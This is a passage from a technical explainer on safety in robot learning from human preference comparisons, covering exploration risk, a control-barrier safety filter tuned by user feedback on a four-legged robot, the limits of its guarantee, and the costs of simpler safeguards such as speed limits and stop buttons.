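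GEAR still needed a lot of preparation. An overhead camera located the TurtleBot by two coloured markers and helped it avoid collisions, and the researchers say such tracking needs considerable tuning. Someone had to nudge the Franka's bowl out of a corner about once every 30 minutes. The tasks were also reversible, unlike one in which a robot could spill a drink. The reachability estimate suits only systems whose movements are slow and settled, which excludes drones and running robots.

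Later research has taken up parts of this approach. Torne and colleagues also used people's comparisons of physical runs, though not while the robot practised. For *CrowdMAPS* (2026), 47 people, 37 of whom had no experience with robot arms, labelled actions for robots that learn by imitation. On most tasks, people became faster and more accurate as they went along. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) addresses the physical strain that reset-free practice puts on the robot. GEAR's counts of answers and hours leave this out, although the motors are in use throughout eight hours of practice even if nobody resets the robot.

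### Why informative runs can be dangerous

A robot that chooses runs to gain information seeks out behaviour it is uncertain about. Some of that behaviour will be unsafe, and the person giving feedback can say so only after the robot has tried it. Balsells and colleagues give no safety guarantee for GEAR and warn that exploration on hardware could be catastrophic.

The expected utility of selection makes this worse because it assumes a bad run does no harm if the person rejects it. In the earlier example of fast and gentle runs, candidate Y scored 0.7 and the safer candidate X scored 0.6. If Y has a 2% chance of causing damage that would subtract 5 on the same scale, the expected loss is 0.1 and Y's advantage disappears. The robot can make this correction only if it already knows roughly how likely the damage is. Comparisons don't provide that probability, since a person may call a run "worse"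 because it was clumsy or because it was dangerous.

### A filter with adjustable caution

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, put a safety filter between the learning program and a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. The filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that should never fall below zero. For one obstacle,

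$$h = d - r - \zeta\cos(\psi-\vartheta)$$

where d is the distance between the centres of robot and obstacle, r is the sum of their radii, and the last term reserves extra room when the robot's heading ψ points in the obstacle's direction ϑ.

At each moment, a simple controller proposes a forward speed and a turning rate, together written as v. The filter changes the command as little as possible while keeping

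$$\dot h - \varphi\lVert L_g h\rVert^2 - a - b\lVert v\rVert \;\ge\; -\alpha h$$

Here ḣ is how fast h changes under the command, and L_g h measures how strongly commands affect h. The constant α determines how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room. The term with φ allows for legs that don't follow the command exactly, and a and b allow for errors in locating the obstacle.

If the robot walks straight at an obstacle, the condition simplifies to a speed limit:

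$$v \le \frac{\alpha h - \varphi - a}{1+b}$$

The robot has to stop when h reaches (φ + a)/α. Large allowances make it stop early, and with several obstacles it may never get through the gaps between them. When the researchers set a and b from worst-case estimates, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards its goal.

They therefore let a user choose the four constants through comparisons. The program used a version of LineCoSpar, which searches for exoskeleton gaits one line at a time. In each round, the robot tried three settings, and the user compared the runs and labelled each "safe" or "unsafe". The program then applied ROIAL's rule for acceptable gaits more strictly, with λ = −0.5 instead of 0.45. It considered only settings whose estimated utility was more than half a standard deviation above 0, the boundary between unsafe and safe. For example, an estimate of 0.2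 qualifies with a standard deviation of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. In 50 simulated searches with a scripted utility, the restriction reduced the number of unsafe settings tried and hardly affected accuracy.

The user judged 90 simulated runs, then 21 in a laboratory and 9 outdoors on grass. The last column below follows from the simplified speed limit:

| Preferred setting after | α | φ | a | b | h when the robot stops |
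|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 m |
| Laboratory | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 m |
| Grass | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 m |

The robot passed between the obstacles in all three environments. At each stage, the preferred setting let it come closer to an obstacle. Different settings may have suited the different surroundings, or the user may have become more confident. With so few physical runs, some of the change could be chance. The final value of α was the highest the program could choose.

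### What the safety guarantee assumes

The filter's guarantee depends on a simplified model in which the robot is a point that moves forward and turns. The model leaves out the legs, so h can stay positive while the robot trips. The guarantee also requires that a separate walking controller keep the tracking error (the gap between commanded and actual movement) below a fixed bound δ, that the cameras locate obstacles to within another fixed bound, and that the obstacles stand still.

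Even under these assumptions, h may fall to −δ²/(4αφ). If the tracking error can reach 0.3 metres per second, this bound allows a violation of up to 1.3 centimetres with the setting from simulation and 4.5 centimetres with the setting from the grass.

The proof also requires a and b to be at least as large as certain worst-case values, but the user could choose lower ones. In the laboratory, b ended at zero, which removed the allowance for location errors that grows with the command. *POLAR* (2022), which presents a toolbox for this kind of learning, describes the experiment as preserving safety guarantees. Cosner and colleagues say, more accurately, that they relax the requirements of a provably safe controller, and they report minor safety violations in simulation. The filter kept every setting somewhat cautious, but the learned settings no longer had the full guarantee.

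Sometimes no command satisfied the filter's condition. The researchers counted these cases as unsafe and limited the robot to 0.3 metres per second forwards and 0.2 backwards.

Barrier methods for legged robots still have some of these weaknesses. *SafeMind* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly assume predictable or bounded disturbances and don't explicitly model the risks from changing terrain, uncertain footholds and perception. It proposes a filter that treats those risks as probabilities.

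### What other safeguards cost

Engineers can also use simpler safeguards, which need less modelling but affect what the robot can learn:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Cost in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | Hard impacts | Longer runs, and no experience of fast or forceful behaviour |
| Collision override | Collisions that sensors can detect in time | Runs that show the override as well as the policy |
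| Simulation first | Failures that the simulator can reproduce | Preferences fitted to the simulator's errors |
| Human stop | Dangers that no sensor or rule covers | Constant attention and unfinished runs |

Halving a robot's speed cuts its impact energy to a quarter, but a 20-second run then takes 40 seconds. In the illustrative budget, this raises the time for 30 comparisons from 30 to 40 minutes. The robot may also learn the wrong behavior if speed changes the task, since a ball rolls differently when pushed gently than when hit.

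A collision override leaves the robot free to move fast in open space. In Kraus and Kuckling's TurtleBot swarm, the override blocked the policy's commands when a collision threatened and turned the robot on the spot until the way was clear. Of everything that changed in the move from simulation to hardware, the override affected behaviour most. It slowed robots that were meant to drive at full speed, but apparently helped those meant to hold a low, steady speed. A person comparing such runs judges the policy and the override together, so the policy may come to rely on the override, for example by driving at walls and letting it do the turning. Including the override in the simulator and logging each time it acts would make this easier to spot.

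Testing in simulation first uses the least robot time. It also suits the start of learning, when the program has no information about which settings are safe. Cosner and colleagues tested their first three settings, which were random, only in simulation. But the later changes in the preferred setting suggest that a person should keep judging after the move to hardware.

A human can stop the robot when a danger arises that nobody anticipated, and by taking over can also teach it where such dangers are. Mo and colleagues mapped how strongly their operator's corrections influenced the bell-pressing arm and found the influence concentrated in the danger zone around the bell. A stop without a takeover teaches the robot less, because it shows no better action and leaves the run unfinished, but the program can still record that run as worse than any safe one.

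People also react slowly. If someone needs half a second to press the stop button, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres, and one moving at 2 metres per second travels another metre. The button is therefore much more useful on a robot that also has a speed limit.
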